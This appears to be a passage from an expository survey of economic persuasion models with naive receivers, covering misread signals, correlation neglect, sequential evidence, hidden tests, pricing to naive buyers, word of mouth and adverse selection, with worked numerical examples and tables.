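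A naive company underestimates how likely sustainable projects are to be profitable, so it is harder to convince. The consultant now has to recommend 72% of the profitable but unsustainable projects. Her success rate falls to 89.2%, and the company's rises to 75.8%.

The two rates add up to 165% either way, because the consultant's recommendation suits both her and the company when they agree about a project, and the decision suits exactly one of them when they disagree. One side's gain from the mistake is therefore the other's loss. Senkov and Kerman prove that the company gains from its mistake only if it underestimates the chance of agreement with the consultant. It does so here, since it thinks the chance is 56% when it is actually 65%.

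The company suffers if it instead overestimates the share of projects that are both sustainable and profitable. Suppose the true share is only 6%, with the overall shares of each feature unchanged, but the naive company still believes it is 10.5%. The consultant can now convince the company without recommending any unsustainable projects, and 3/7 of the sustainable but loss-making ones go ahead. The company is right only 63.6% of the time, less often than if it had never asked for advice.

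### Mistaking one result for another

In *Misinterpreted Persuasion*, Sun (2024) considers a receiver who sometimes mistakes one result for another. Sun's example is a politician and a voter, but the model is that of the prosecutor and the judge. A judge may misread a report of guilt as one of innocence, which hurts the prosecutor, or a report of innocence as one of guilt, which helps her. The table uses Sun's formulas, with a prior of 30% and an error rate of 10%. An aware judge knows how often he makes each mistake, and an unaware one thinks he makes none.

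| Reports the judge misreads | Aware judge: convictions / correct verdicts | Unaware judge: convictions / correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% / 70% | 60% / 70% |
| 10% of "guilty" reports | 54% / 70% | 54% / 70% |
| 10% of "innocent" reports | 60% / 70% | 64% / 66% |
| 10% of both | 54% / 70% | 58% / 66% |

Misreading alone does not hurt an aware judge. He allows for his own errors, so the prosecutor must still raise his belief in the defendant's guilt to 50%, and any harm falls on her. When he misreads reports of innocence, she compensates by incriminating fewer innocent people. But she cannot compensate enough if the prior probability of guilt is too low. If he misreads 10% of "innocent" reports and fewer than about 9% of defendants are guilty, even a perfect investigation cannot persuade him to convict, because too many of the reports he reads as "guilty" are misread reports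 of innocence.

The unaware judge does not allow for his misreadings, so the prosecutor uses her standard experiment. Some of his mistakes give her extra convictions, all of them wrongful. If he misreads "guilty" and "innocent" reports equally often, 10% of the time, she gains overall when the prior probability of guilt is below 25%. With a prior of 10%, most reports are "innocent", so his misreadings mostly help her, and her conviction rate rises from 20% to 26%. With a prior of 40%, it falls from 80% to 74%.

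Confirmation bias reverses this pattern. In Sun's version, the judge misreads only results that go against his initial leaning. With a low prior, he sometimes mistakes a report of guilt for one of innocence, which hurts the prosecutor. With a prior between 25% and 50%, an unaware judge instead misreads reports of innocence, which helps the prosecutor.

Sun also shows that the concave-envelope method fails here, however rare the errors are. An aware judge knows he may have misread an "innocent" report as "guilty", so what he should believe after reading "guilty" depends on how often the experiment produces "innocent" reports. The prosecutor therefore has to choose both posteriors together.

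### Categories that are too coarse

A receiver may also fail to distinguish some of the states. In an example from *Information Design with Frame Choice* (Evsyukova, Innocenti and Lomys, 2024), a household chooses between a fixed-rate and a floating-rate loan, and an adviser always wants it to take the floating rate. Interest rates will stay low with probability 30%, rise mildly with probability 65% or rise sharply with probability 5%. Compared with a fixed rate, a floating rate is worth 1, −1 or −10 to the household in these cases.

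If the household understands all three cases, the adviser recommends the floating rate whenever rates will stay low and 6/13 of the time when they will rise mildly. The household takes the floating rate 60% of the time and breaks even on average.

Suppose instead that the household thinks rates will either stay low or become "high", and imagines "high" as a mild rise. It gives "high" a probability of 65%, and judges the advice by what the adviser does before a mild rise. The adviser can therefore recommend the floating rate before every sharp rise without making the advice look worse. The household now takes the floating rate 70% of the time, and its average payoff falls from 0 to −0.55, mostly because of the rare sharp rises.

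Evsyukova and colleagues show that requiring the adviser to explain the difference between the two kinds of rise can leave the household worse off. Suppose the household's idea of "high" gives a weight of 3/4 to a mild rise and 1/4 to a sharp one. It then thinks that "high" has a probability of 50% and that a floating rate would be worth −3.25 in that case. This makes it cautious, so the adviser can persuade it to take the floating rate only 17/30 of the time (about 57%). An explanation would raise this to 60%, so the adviser is happy to provide one. But the household would then take the floating rate before more of the mild rises, and its average payoff would fall from 0.033 to 0.

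### Senders who also explain the result

Ichihashi and Meng (2021), in *The Design and Interpretation of Information*, let the sender influence how the receiver reads the result, unlike the models so far. She publicly chooses an experiment, both sides see the outcome, and she then proposes an interpretation, which is a different set of error rates for the experiment. The receiver adopts the proposed rates if they make the observed result at least as likely as the true rates do.

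Suppose a treatment has an even chance of working, and a perfect trial shows that it doesn't work. Under the true experiment, this result has a probability of 1/2. The researcher can claim that such trials come out negative whether or not the treatment works, which would give the result a probability of 1. Her story fits the data better, so the receiver adopts it and still thinks the treatment has an even chance of working. The model assumes that she cannot reverse the meaning of a result and present a failed trial as evidence of success. Without this restriction, she could make the receiver believe anything.

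With two states, the sender can do as well as possible by using interpretations only to pull the receiver's belief back towards the prior. This doesn't help the prosecutor, because after a result that shows innocence she could raise the judge's belief in guilt from zero to at most 30%, and the judge would still acquit.

The sender can gain when there are many receivers with different cutoffs. Ichihashi and Meng give the example of a public agency that wants people to wear masks. Masks are worth 1 if they work and 0 if they do not, and each person wears one if the probability that masks work is at least his personal cost of wearing one. Suppose the prior probability that masks work is 1/2. The share of people with costs below c is √c in a first population, where low costs are common, and c² in a second, where high costs are common.

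| | Share wearing masks: without / with interpretation | Average payoff per person: without / with interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low costs common | 71% / 85% | 0.236 / 0.274 |
| High costs common | 50% / 62.5% | 0.167 / 0.125 |

If low costs are common and the agency cannot interpret results, it prefers to run no trial, because it would lose more from bad news than it would gain from good news. If it can explain bad news away, it runs a fully informative trial. Some people then wear masks that do not work, but this harm is smaller than the benefit to others from the good news when masks do work. If high costs are common, the agency would run the full trial even without interpreting the results, so explaining bad news away only leads some people to wear masks that do not work.

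Ichihashi and Meng prove that both patterns are general. Interpretation benefits both sides if the share of people with costs below c is a strictly concave function of c, and it hurts the receivers if that function is strictly convex. The power to interpret can make the sender's best experiment less informative only when there are three or more states. She may then design an experiment that does not distinguish a bad state from a better one, to avoid a result that would be hard to explain away.

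## How far can a sender go with repeated signals and hidden tests?

If 30% of products are good and a careful buyer needs at least a 50% chance of getting a good one, a seller who shows her one test result can persuade her to buy at most 60% of the time, as in the prosecutor's problem. The seller can beat this limit if the buyer counts the same evidence more than once.

Suppose a review is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the product is good as if it is bad. The prior odds that the product is good are 3 to 7, or 0.43. The review raises them to 0.64, which is a probability of 39%. If the seller posts the same review on three websites, the correct probability is still 39%. A buyer who thinks three different customers wrote the reviews multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times. He gets odds of 1.45, or a probability of 59%, and buys the product.

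Economists call this mistake correlation neglect: treating signals as independent news when they copy or otherwise depend on one another. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a receiver who knows how informative each signal is by itself but thinks that, given the state, the signals are independent. If μᵢ(ω) is the correct belief after signal i alone, his belief after m signals is proportional to

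μ₁(ω) × … × μₘ(ω) / μ(ω)^(m−1).

The extra copies of the evidence remain after the division removes the extra copies of the prior. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* distinguishes neglecting the correlation between messages, as here, from neglecting the correlation between states, as the company did when it thought profitability and sustainability were unrelated.

The more copies the seller can post, the weaker the review can be. To raise the buyer's belief that the product is good from 30% to 50%, the evidence must multiply the odds by 7/3. With ten copies, each has to multiply them by only about 1.09, so a review that appears for every good product can also appear for (3/7)^(1/10), or 92%, of the bad ones.

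| Copies | Bad products that get the review | Buyer's belief after seeing it | Correct belief | Purchases | Buyer's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 65% | 50% | 40% | 76% | 54% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 36% | 83% | 47% |
| 10 | 92% | 50% | 32% | 94% | 36% |

A sophisticated buyer refuses to buy if there are two or more copies of a review. If a share α of buyers neglect correlation, ten copies are therefore better for the sender than a single review only when α is above about 64%. This comparison is an inference, because the model by Levy and colleagues has a single receiver.

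### Different beliefs in different states

Sending copies of a signal is enough for a sender who wants the receiver to hold the same belief whatever the truth is. Levy and colleagues also consider an "evil" sender, who wants to mislead the receiver in both states. The state is 0 or 1 with equal chance. She wants him to assign state 1 a probability of at least 2/3 when the state is 0, and at most 1/3 when it is 1.

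The sender succeeds a third of the time with one signal and 41% of the time with two copies of a weaker signal. More copies cannot raise her success rate above one half, because a signal that points to state 1 must appear more often in state 1 than in state 0.

The sender does better if the signals disagree. For example, she can send three signals that are each right 2/3 of the time. In state 1, all three point to 1 half the time; otherwise, two point to 0 and one points to 1. In state 0 she does the reverse. A naive receiver who sees two 0s and a 1 puts the probability of state 1 at 1/3, so she fools him half the time. Someone who knew the pattern would never be wrong, since two 0s and a 1 appear only in state 1.

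With ten signals that are each right 60% of the time, the sender fools the receiver two-thirds of the time. With 100 signals in the same pattern, each right 52.9% of the time, she fools him 89% of the time. In those cases, 47 signals point to the truth and 53 point away from it. Honest, independent signals would often produce such a split, so he has no reason to be suspicious. In the other 11% of cases, all 100 signals agree, which should make him suspicious.

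Levy and colleagues prove that this works in general. Choose any target belief for each state, as false as you like. With enough signals, the sender can bring the receiver's belief as close as she wants to the target for the true state, with a probability that approaches one. Two effects combine to produce the result:

- The receiver adds up the signals as if they were independent, so a slight surplus in one direction moves his belief a long way, even if each signal is nearly worthless.
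- Nearly worthless signals appear almost equally often in every state, so the sender has almost complete freedom to decide which ones appear together.

In the proof, each signal's accuracy exceeds chance by 1/√m. The surplus the sender needs grows only in proportion to √m, so it becomes a negligible share of the m signals as m grows.

The theorem assumes that the sender can commit to the joint pattern of all the signals, that she can send as many as she likes and that the receiver perceives no correlation among them. Levy and colleagues call this a worst case. They don't analyse a receiver who suspects some correlation, as real people may well do when dozens of sources repeat one another. The table is more relevant to practice than the theorem, because two or three copies already mislead the receiver considerably.

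Rival senders may also coordinate their signals. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2021), in *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, model competing political campaigns aimed at voters with correlation neglect. They find that the best coordination makes pieces of good news negatively correlated and sometimes makes bad news fully correlated.

### Releasing evidence in steps

A receiver with correlation neglect reads any single signal correctly. Other receivers misread each signal, like the judge who moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. Azrieli and Das (2026) ask in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* what a sender gains by giving such a receiver evidence in steps. They assume the receiver uses his latest belief as the prior for the next signal.

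The order of the evidence then matters. With a prior of 50% and two tests that are each right 75% of the time, one favourable and one unfavourable result should cancel out. If the favourable result comes first, the half-way judge goes up to 62.5% and then down to 49.1%. If it comes second, he ends at 50.9%.

A sender can also exploit the fact that this judge never becomes certain. With a 30% prior of guilt, the best single investigation gets him to convict 43% of the time. When that investigation proves a defendant innocent, the judge still sees a 15% chance of guilt. The prosecutor can then run a second test that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3.1% of innocent ones. If it incriminates this defendant, the judge calculates a posterior of 85% and moves his belief half-way there, from 15% to 50%, which is enough to convict. This raises the conviction rate to 44.6%, and more rounds can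 raise it further.

But even an endless sequence of tests cannot produce convictions more than 72% of the time. When the defendant is innocent, the judge's final belief in guilt cannot exceed the 30% prior on average, so it can reach the 50% needed to convict in at most 60% of those cases. If every guilty defendant is also convicted, the total is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

A sender who wants to raise the receiver's average belief can gain by repeating only good news. Suppose a product is good with probability 50%. With one experiment, the half-way receiver's beliefs average 50% whatever the sender does. But if she reveals whether the product is good and repeats the signal only when it is, his belief ends at 25% for bad products and approaches 100% for good ones, so the average approaches 62.5%. Azrieli and Das found a strategy that reaches 63.5% and showed that no strategy can exceed 75%.

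They look for updating rules that a sender can exploit in this way. They consider rules under which the receiver never rules out any state and eventually arrives at a posterior if he keeps getting evidence that supports it. In problems like the prosecutor's, with two actions and a sender who always prefers the same one, the sender always gains from using a sequence of experiments instead of one if and only if the rule meets a further condition. With two states, the condition is that no experiment pushes the receiver's belief the same way whatever the result. If some experiment does, there is a problem in which it persuades him every time, and a sequence cannot improve on that. The half-way rule meets the condition.

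Repetition can help the receiver too. Suppose a doctor shares a patient's interests, and the patient accepts a treatment only if he thinks the chance that it works is at least 2/3. He starts at 50%, and conclusive evidence moves his belief only a quarter of the way to certainty. One conclusive demonstration that the treatment works leaves him at 62.5%, so he refuses. A second takes him to 71.9%, and he accepts. Azrieli and Das show that when sender and receiver have the same preferences, a sequence of experiments helps exactly when one experiment can't achieve what full information would.

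The timing of evidence doesn't affect some people who misread it. They meet Kobayashi's condition that signals lead to the same belief whether they arrive together or separately. A judge who takes the square root of every likelihood ratio underreacts to evidence but, unlike the half-way judge, meets this condition, because the ratios still multiply in any order.

The timing of the mistake also matters. Azrieli and Das note that sequences of signals would be useless if the judge updated correctly throughout and moved only half-way at the end. Their receiver also differs from one with correlation neglect. The order of signals does not affect what that receiver believes, and a sender with enough signals can lead them to almost any belief.

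### Tests that the receiver never sees

In all these cases the receiver sees every result. A sender who can run tests in private has another option, which is to run several and show one. Let the prior be 1/2 and let each test be right 80% of the time. A naive receiver who sees one favourable result puts the probability that the product is good at 80%. If the sender could run five tests and show one success, she would have a success to show with probability 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% for a good product and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67.2% for a bad one. The correct posterior is

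0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.672) ≈ 0.60.

With ten tests it is 53%. If the receiver thinks one test and five tests are equally likely, it is 67%.

Hidden results are common in medicine. Of 4,209 clinical trials due to report to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9% did so within the required year, according to a study cited by Dai and colleagues. In their model, the sender chooses a public experiment and then learns her capacity, the largest number of hidden tests she can run. She runs these tests one at a time. The receiver is sophisticated, so her actual belief may differ from the "naive belief" that takes the disclosed results at face value.

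If the receiver knows the sender's capacity, suspicion does not hurt the sender, because she can publish enough extra results to account for her full capacity and so prove that none are missing. The extra trials can be worthless, with results that do not depend on the drug. In every equilibrium, a drug company with a known capacity therefore gets its commitment payoff, which is what it would get if it could promise to run no hidden trials.

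### When suspicion is costly

If the receiver doesn't know the sender's capacity, the outcome depends on whether the sender would want to reveal more after her best public experiment. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the receiver's three actions are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. The sender could be a drug company and the receiver a doctor who prescribes the drug to all patients if the chance that it works is at least 2/3, to some if it is at least 1/3, and otherwise to nobody. The prior chance is 1/4. With commitment, the company would design a trial that leads the doctor to put the chance at 1/3 three-quarters of the time and at zero otherwise, for an average payoff of 1.5.

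Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company can run one hidden trial. At a belief of 1/3, it would want to learn whether the drug works and publish the result only if it does. The doctor would then take silence as bad news and lower her belief from 1/3 to 1/5, at which point she prescribes to nobody. The company must therefore make its public trial more demanding. Dai and colleagues derive a formula for this kind of case, which gives the company at most 1.31. In that equilibrium, a favourable public trial followed by silence has a face value of 4/9, but the correct belief is 1/3.

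Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender couldn't gain by proving any state that the belief leaves possible. The belief of 1/3 is not credible, because proof that the drug works would raise the sender's payoff from 2 to 3. The prosecutor's best investigation produces only credible beliefs. It leaves the judge's belief in guilt at either zero or 50%, and 50% is already enough for a conviction, so proof of guilt would add nothing.

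They assume that the sender prefers higher actions and that higher states make the receiver favour higher actions. They prove that the sender can then get her commitment payoff, whatever the receiver believes about how many tests she can run, if and only if every belief produced by her best experiment is credible. If one is not, a sender with an extra test can copy a sender without it, then use the extra test to reveal the state and publish the result only if it is good news. Each extra test would therefore raise her payoff by at least some minimum amount. Payoffs have an upper limit, so this can't continue over many extra tests, and she can't get the commitment payoff when many capacities are about equally likely.

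If the receiver is nearly sure how many hidden tests the sender can run, some equilibrium gives the sender almost her commitment payoff. But if there is any chance that she can run arbitrarily many, there is also an equilibrium in which she reveals everything in her public experiment, because the receiver would assume the worst about anything she left open. The earlier working paper by Dai and colleagues shows that the main results still hold when each extra test has a small cost.

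### When every test is private

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) also remove the public experiment and reach a conclusion more favourable to the sender. She can still get her commitment payoff if she can always run at least one test and the receiver has a "punishing action", one that the sender never prefers to the actions she is aiming for. Such an action always exists if her preferences do not depend on the state.

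In one example, a product is good with probability 1/2, and the receiver adopts it if he thinks the chance that it is good is at least 3/4. Suppose the sender can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on. She repeats a test that every good product and 20% of bad ones pass, and shows the receiver a pass if she gets one. Taken at face value, a pass implies an 83% chance that the product is good, but the receiver allows for hidden failures and puts the chance at exactly 75%. The sender has made the test more demanding to offset his suspicion, and the probability of adoption is 67%, the same as under commitment.

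The two papers reach seemingly conflicting results mainly because they differ in what the receiver may believe after seeing unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart's main result allows him to dismiss such evidence, even conclusive proof that a drug works, so the sender isn't tempted to reveal more. Dai and colleagues require him to accept what the evidence proves, which seems more reasonable. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, their condition for state-independent preferences becomes the credibility condition of Dai and colleagues. Their result also breaks down in the adoption example if the sender may be unable to run any test. The receiver must then reject the product when the sender is silent, so he rejects some good products, which never happens under commitment.

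### What this implies for naive receivers

Neither paper on hidden tests includes a naive receiver. The conclusions below are inferences from their examples, not results that the authors prove.

Uncertainty about capacity hurts a sender when receivers are sophisticated but helps when they are naive. In the earlier example, the drug company has a 50% chance of a hidden trial. If all doctors are naive, it can keep the public trial that leaves their belief that the drug works at 1/3, then run a hidden trial that every effective drug and a quarter of ineffective ones pass. A pass raises their belief to 2/3. If the drug fails, the company says nothing and their belief stays at 1/3. The company's average payoff is 1.69, compared with 1.5 under commitment and at most 1.31 with sophisticated doctors.

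Knowing how many tests a sender can run does not protect naive receivers either. The company publishes worthless trials only to reassure doctors who would otherwise be suspicious. If nobody is suspicious, it does better to run informative trials and hide the failures. Similarly, even if everyone knows that a prosecutor can run five private tests, she could use her standard test each time and show one incriminating result. Naive judges would then convict 96% of defendants, including 94% of the innocent.

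Sophisticated receivers may offer naive ones some protection. In the adoption example, a sender who faced only naive receivers could use a weaker test, which a third of bad products pass. Adoption would rise from 67% to 75%, and all the extra adoptions would be of bad products. Sophisticated receivers would refuse to adopt a product that passed this test, because they would put the chance that it was good at 2/3. If the sender must choose one of these two tests for a mixed audience, she switches to the weaker one only when α, the share of naive receivers, is above 8/9.

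Taking a result at face value can move a person's belief in the wrong direction. Arieli and Stewart give an example with two equally likely states in which the sender can run three tests and wants the receiver to lean towards the truth without becoming too confident. She uses one test to learn the state and the other two to run copies of a noisy test whose "state 1" result is more common in state 0. When the state is 1, the sender shows a "state 1" result if either copy produces one. A sophisticated receiver, who knows how the sender chooses what to show, then puts the probability of state 1 at 67%. A naive receiver, who knows only the test's error rates, would lower it from 50% to 42%.

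## How does a single seller set its price when buyers are naive?

In the ski-resort example the price was fixed, so the resort could profit from naive customers only by getting more of them to accept. A seller that sets its own price can also charge them more.

Suppose such a seller raises its price slightly. It earns a little more from everyone who still buys, but it loses the whole price from each buyer who was only just willing to pay the old one. Naive buyers overrate what they are shown, so more of them are willing to buy at a given price, which makes a rise more attractive. But their mistake also changes how many buyers are close to giving up, and if there are more of these, a rise costs more sales. The best price balances the two effects:

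p = (number of buyers) / (number of buyers lost per unit rise in price).

### One price for everyone

As in the earlier case, there are two attributes, each equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, and the outside option is worth R = 1. The resort now posts a price p, and serving a customer costs it nothing. Hoffmann and colleagues do not work out this case, so the figures below extend their example.

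A customer buys if she values the offer at 1 + p or more. When she sees a component x, this gives the following demand curves, where D is the share of customers who buy:

- Random component: she values the offer at x + 1/2 and buys if x ≥ 1/2 + p, so D = 1/2 − p.
- Larger component, sophisticated customer: she values it at 1.5x and buys if x ≥ (2/3)(1 + p). Both components fall below a level t with probability t², so D = 1 − (4/9)(1 + p)².
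- Larger component, naive customer: he values it at x + 1/2 and buys if x ≥ 1/2 + p, so D = 1 − (1/2 + p)².

The resort's revenue is pD. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best price in each case:

- Random: 1/2 − 2p = 0, so p = 0.250.
- Sophisticated: 3p² + 4p = 5/4, so p = (√31 − 4)/6 ≈ 0.261.
- Naive: 3p² + 2p = 3/4, so p = (√13 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.268.

The customer's true surplus is what she gains over her outside option after paying. Under selection, an offer whose larger component is x is worth 1.5x on average. The surplus is therefore the integral of (1.5x − 1 − p) · 2x from the lowest x that leads to a purchase up to 1. With a random component, it is the integral of x − 1/2 − p.

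| | Random component | Larger component, sophisticated buyers | Larger component, naive buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best posted price | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.268 |
| Lowest visible component that leads to a purchase | 0.750 | 0.841 | 0.768 |
| Share who buy | 25% | 29% | 41% |
| Resort's revenue per customer | 0.063 | 0.077 | 0.110 |
| Buyer surplus per customer | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| Total gain | 0.094 | 0.113 | 0.137 |

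Selection raises the resort's revenue from naive customers by 76% but its price by only 7%, so most of the gain comes from extra sales. At a price of 0.25, selection increases the share of naive customers willing to buy by three-quarters, from 25% to about 44%. But it also increases by half the number who would stop buying if the price rose, which cancels most of the incentive to charge more.

The price still cannot fall, whatever the distribution F of the components. Let t be the lowest visible component that leads to a purchase. If the visible component is random, the share of naive customers who buy is 1 − F(t). If it is the larger of the two, the share is 1 − F(t)², which equals (1 − F(t))(1 + F(t)). Selection therefore multiplies sales by 1 + F(t), which grows as the price and t rise, so selection is most useful at high prices. The argument does not extend to sophisticated customers,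 because selection lowers some of their valuations.

When values are uniform, selection hurts the naive customer only by raising the price. If the price stayed at 0.25, his surplus would be 0.031 with or without selection. The higher price reduces his surplus to 0.027, although he expects 0.050. About 30% of naive customers who buy lose on average, because they see a component between 0.768 and 0.845, which is high enough to persuade them to buy but too low to justify the price.

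Despite these bad purchases, the total gain is largest when customers are naive. A single seller charges too much and turns away many people for whom the offer is worth having, and overoptimism leads some of them to buy. The resort's profit rises by more than the total gain does.

In a mixed audience, each group affects the other through the price. If half the customers are naive, the resort's best price under selection is 0.265. Sophisticated customers then get 0.035, slightly less than if all customers were sophisticated, and naive customers get slightly more than if all were naive.

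When the resort sets its own price, it also no longer wants to promise sophisticated customers that it will not select. At R = 0.6, it wanted to make that promise when the price was fixed, but if it can post its best price, it earns 0.231 per sophisticated customer with selection and only 0.203 without. Selection increases sales to sophisticated customers whenever they need a valuation above 3/4 to buy. The best price under random disclosure already raises the required valuation, R + p, to (R + 1.5)/2, which is never below 3/4. The higher price therefore moves the resort from a mass market to a niche one, where selection increases sales.

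### A different price for each buyer

Now suppose the resort knows how much each customer values the offer and charges each one exactly the gain they perceive. A naive customer who sees x pays x − 1/2, and a sophisticated one pays 1.5x − 1. Customers who perceive no gain do not buy, but the averages below include them.

| | Random component | Larger component, sophisticated buyers | Larger component, naive buyers |
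|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.208 |
| True gain before paying | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.125 |
| Buyer surplus | 0 | 0 | −0.083 |

A sophisticated customer breaks even, because the gain she perceives is correct on average. A naive customer pays 0.208 on average for a true gain of 0.125, so he loses 0.083. The loss is larger for naive customers who pay less. Someone who sees 0.9 pays 0.40 for an average gain of 0.35 and loses 0.05, while someone who sees 0.5 pays nothing but loses 0.25, because he gives up an outside option worth 1 for an offer worth 0.75.

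These figures match what Hoffmann and colleagues prove for personalised prices in general. A single seller leaves sophisticated buyers with exactly their outside option, whether or not it selects. Naive buyers would be better off staying out of the market, whatever the distribution, because selection always leads them to overpay for the hidden component.

They also show that a seller with personalised prices always prefers to select, whether or not buyers expect it. The seller earns U − R from a buyer who values the offer at U if this difference is positive, and nothing otherwise. It collects the full increase when a high valuation rises and loses nothing when a low valuation falls further, so it gains when selection spreads valuations out. A rule requiring customers' consent to data collection can help a seller with fixed prices keep a promise not to select, but a seller with personalised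 prices doesn't want to make that promise.

A ban on collecting the data would restore random disclosure. In the uniform case, naive customers would gain 0.083 and the resort would lose the same amount. If all customers were sophisticated, the resort would lose 0.023 and nobody would gain. The case for banning data collection by a single seller that sets personal prices therefore depends on some of its customers being naive.

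Sellers cannot always charge personal prices. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that customers who get a low price for a physical good can resell it to those who face a high one. Customers may also object to unequal prices as unfair, and hotels try to keep their rates the same across booking channels. Exploitation can also be self-limiting. In *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026), which models naivety differently, buyers can invest in becoming sophisticated, and more of them do when naive buyers have more to lose.

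### When more precise word of mouth hurts a good firm

How buyers interpret information also affects prices when the seller can't control what they hear. Foroughifar and Soberman (2022), in *Is More Precise Word of Mouth Better for a High Quality Firm?*, study a firm that knows whether its new product is good or bad. Buyers think the two are equally likely, and each hears one report from a friend, a reviewer or a stranger online. Half the reports are precise, meaning they are right with probability h, and the rest are guesses that are right half the time.

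Unlike sophisticated buyers, naive buyers in this model cannot tell a precise report from a guess, so they treat every report as right with the average probability, (h + 1/2)/2. This is a milder mistake than ignoring selection, because their beliefs are correct on average and they lack only this one piece of information.

Both kinds of buyer try to infer quality from the price, but in the main version of the model they learn nothing from it. If a price proved that a firm was good, everyone would buy at that price, so a bad firm would charge it too. Good and bad firms therefore charge the same price, the one that is best for a good firm.

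Let a good product be worth 1 and a bad one 0. If all buyers are naive, the firm has two sensible options:

- It can charge (3 − 2h)/4, which even buyers with an unfavourable report will pay, and sell to everyone.
- It can charge (1 + 2h)/4 and sell only to buyers with a favourable report. If the product is good, these are a fraction (1 + 2h)/4 of all buyers.

A good firm earns (3 − 2h)/4 from the low price and ((1 + 2h)/4)² from the high one. The low price is more profitable until h reaches about 0.74. Below that level, more precise reports reduce even a good firm's profit. Some of its potential buyers hear an unfavourable report, and they take it more seriously when reports are more reliable, so the firm has to cut its price to keep them. Above 0.74, the firm charges the high price and stops selling to these buyers. Greater precision then raises its profit, because more buyers hear a favourable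 report and each of them will pay more.

If all buyers are sophisticated, the turning point comes earlier, at h = 0.6. Sophisticated buyers with a precise unfavourable report will pay only 1 − h, so the firm stops selling to them at that point and raises its price to 0.50, which is what buyers with only a guess will pay.

The table gives the price, followed by the profit of a good firm and of a bad one.

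| h | Naive buyers: price / good firm / bad firm | Sophisticated buyers: price / good firm / bad firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.43 / 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.42 / 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.53 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.49 / 0.26 |

A bad firm always loses from greater precision. A good firm prefers sophisticated buyers only when h is between about 0.67 and 0.87. At h = 0.95, when the best reports are very reliable, it earns more from naive buyers. Half of the sophisticated buyers know they have heard only a guess and will pay no more than 0.50. The firm keeps its price low enough for them, so those who have heard reliable praise pay less than they would be willing to. Naive buyers cannot tell guesses from reliable reports, so all who hear praise will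 pay 0.73.

Teaching buyers to recognise good sources can reduce the firm's profit. At h = 0.95, as the naive share α falls from 100% to 47%, a good firm's profit falls from 0.53 to 0.43, because people who learn that the praise they heard was a guess stop buying. The firm then cuts its price to 0.50. As α falls further, its profit rises to 0.49, because people who learn that the criticism they heard was a guess start buying. Foroughifar and Soberman conclude that firms have little reason to educate buyers when a kind of product is new and few buyers are sophisticated.

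The price can reveal something about quality if a bad product is also worth a fair amount. Suppose a bad product is worth 0.22, precise reports are always right and all buyers are naive. In one equilibrium, a good firm charges 0.88, while a bad firm charges 0.88 about 55% of the time and 0.22 otherwise. The low price then proves that the product is bad, and the high price is modest evidence that it is good. Naive buyers interpret these prices correctly, even though they cannot judge how precise a report is.

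### A price that only some buyers can read

*Optimal Trade Mechanisms with Adverse Selection and Inferential Mistakes* (Murooka and Yamashita, 2021) studies buyers who miss what a price implies. The seller owns an item worth v to her and more to the buyer, but only she knows v. The naive buyer is fully cursed, so he infers nothing about v from the seller's offer.

Suppose an item is worth v to the seller and 1.5v to the buyer, where v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a price p, only sellers with v below p want to sell. Their items are worth 0.75p to the buyer on average, so a sophisticated buyer refuses every price and there is no trade, even though trade would always create value. A naive buyer thinks any item on offer is worth 0.75 on average and will pay that much. Sellers with v below 0.75 accept, and their items are worth about 0.56 to the buyer on average. Including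 cases with no sale, the buyer loses 0.14 on average and the seller gains 0.28.

Naive buyers can make trade possible for other buyers in the same market. Suppose the item is worth either 0 or 1 to the seller, with a 40% chance of 1, and is again worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer. Suppose also that 70% of buyers are naive and will pay up to 0.6 for any item. A marketplace lets the seller choose between prices of 0.6 and 1, but she doesn't know which kind of buyer she faces.

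- Sellers of worthless items choose 0.6. Naive buyers accept, and sophisticated buyers see that such a low price means a worthless item and refuse.
- Sellers of valuable items choose 1. Sophisticated buyers accept, since the item is worth 1.5 to them, while naive buyers think it is overpriced.

The high price is credible because a worthless item earns more on average at the low price (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) than at the high one (0.3 × 1 = 0.30). Naive buyers pay for the bad items, which keeps those items away from sophisticated buyers. A sophisticated buyer gains 0.20 on average and a naive one loses 0.36.

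This arrangement works only if enough buyers are naive. If α falls below 62.5%, sellers of worthless items would also rather charge 1, and the marketplace can prevent this only by letting trades at the high price go through less often. The total gain from trade is therefore largest when α is 62.5%, and educating more buyers after that reduces it. In the uniform case, educating any buyers reduces the gain, because trade with naive buyers also creates value.

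Sophisticated buyers can also make naive buyers worse off. When v varies continuously, a high price that sophisticated buyers accept attracts the better of the sellers who would otherwise have sold to naive buyers. Naive buyers then pay the same price for worse items.

Yamashita and Murooka prove in *Adverse selection and bounded rationality* that if sophisticated buyers alone would never trade, any arrangement that produces trade makes buyers lose overall, whatever mistake the naive ones make. Sophisticated buyers therefore could not fully compensate naive ones. In the example, the average loss across all buyers is 0.19.

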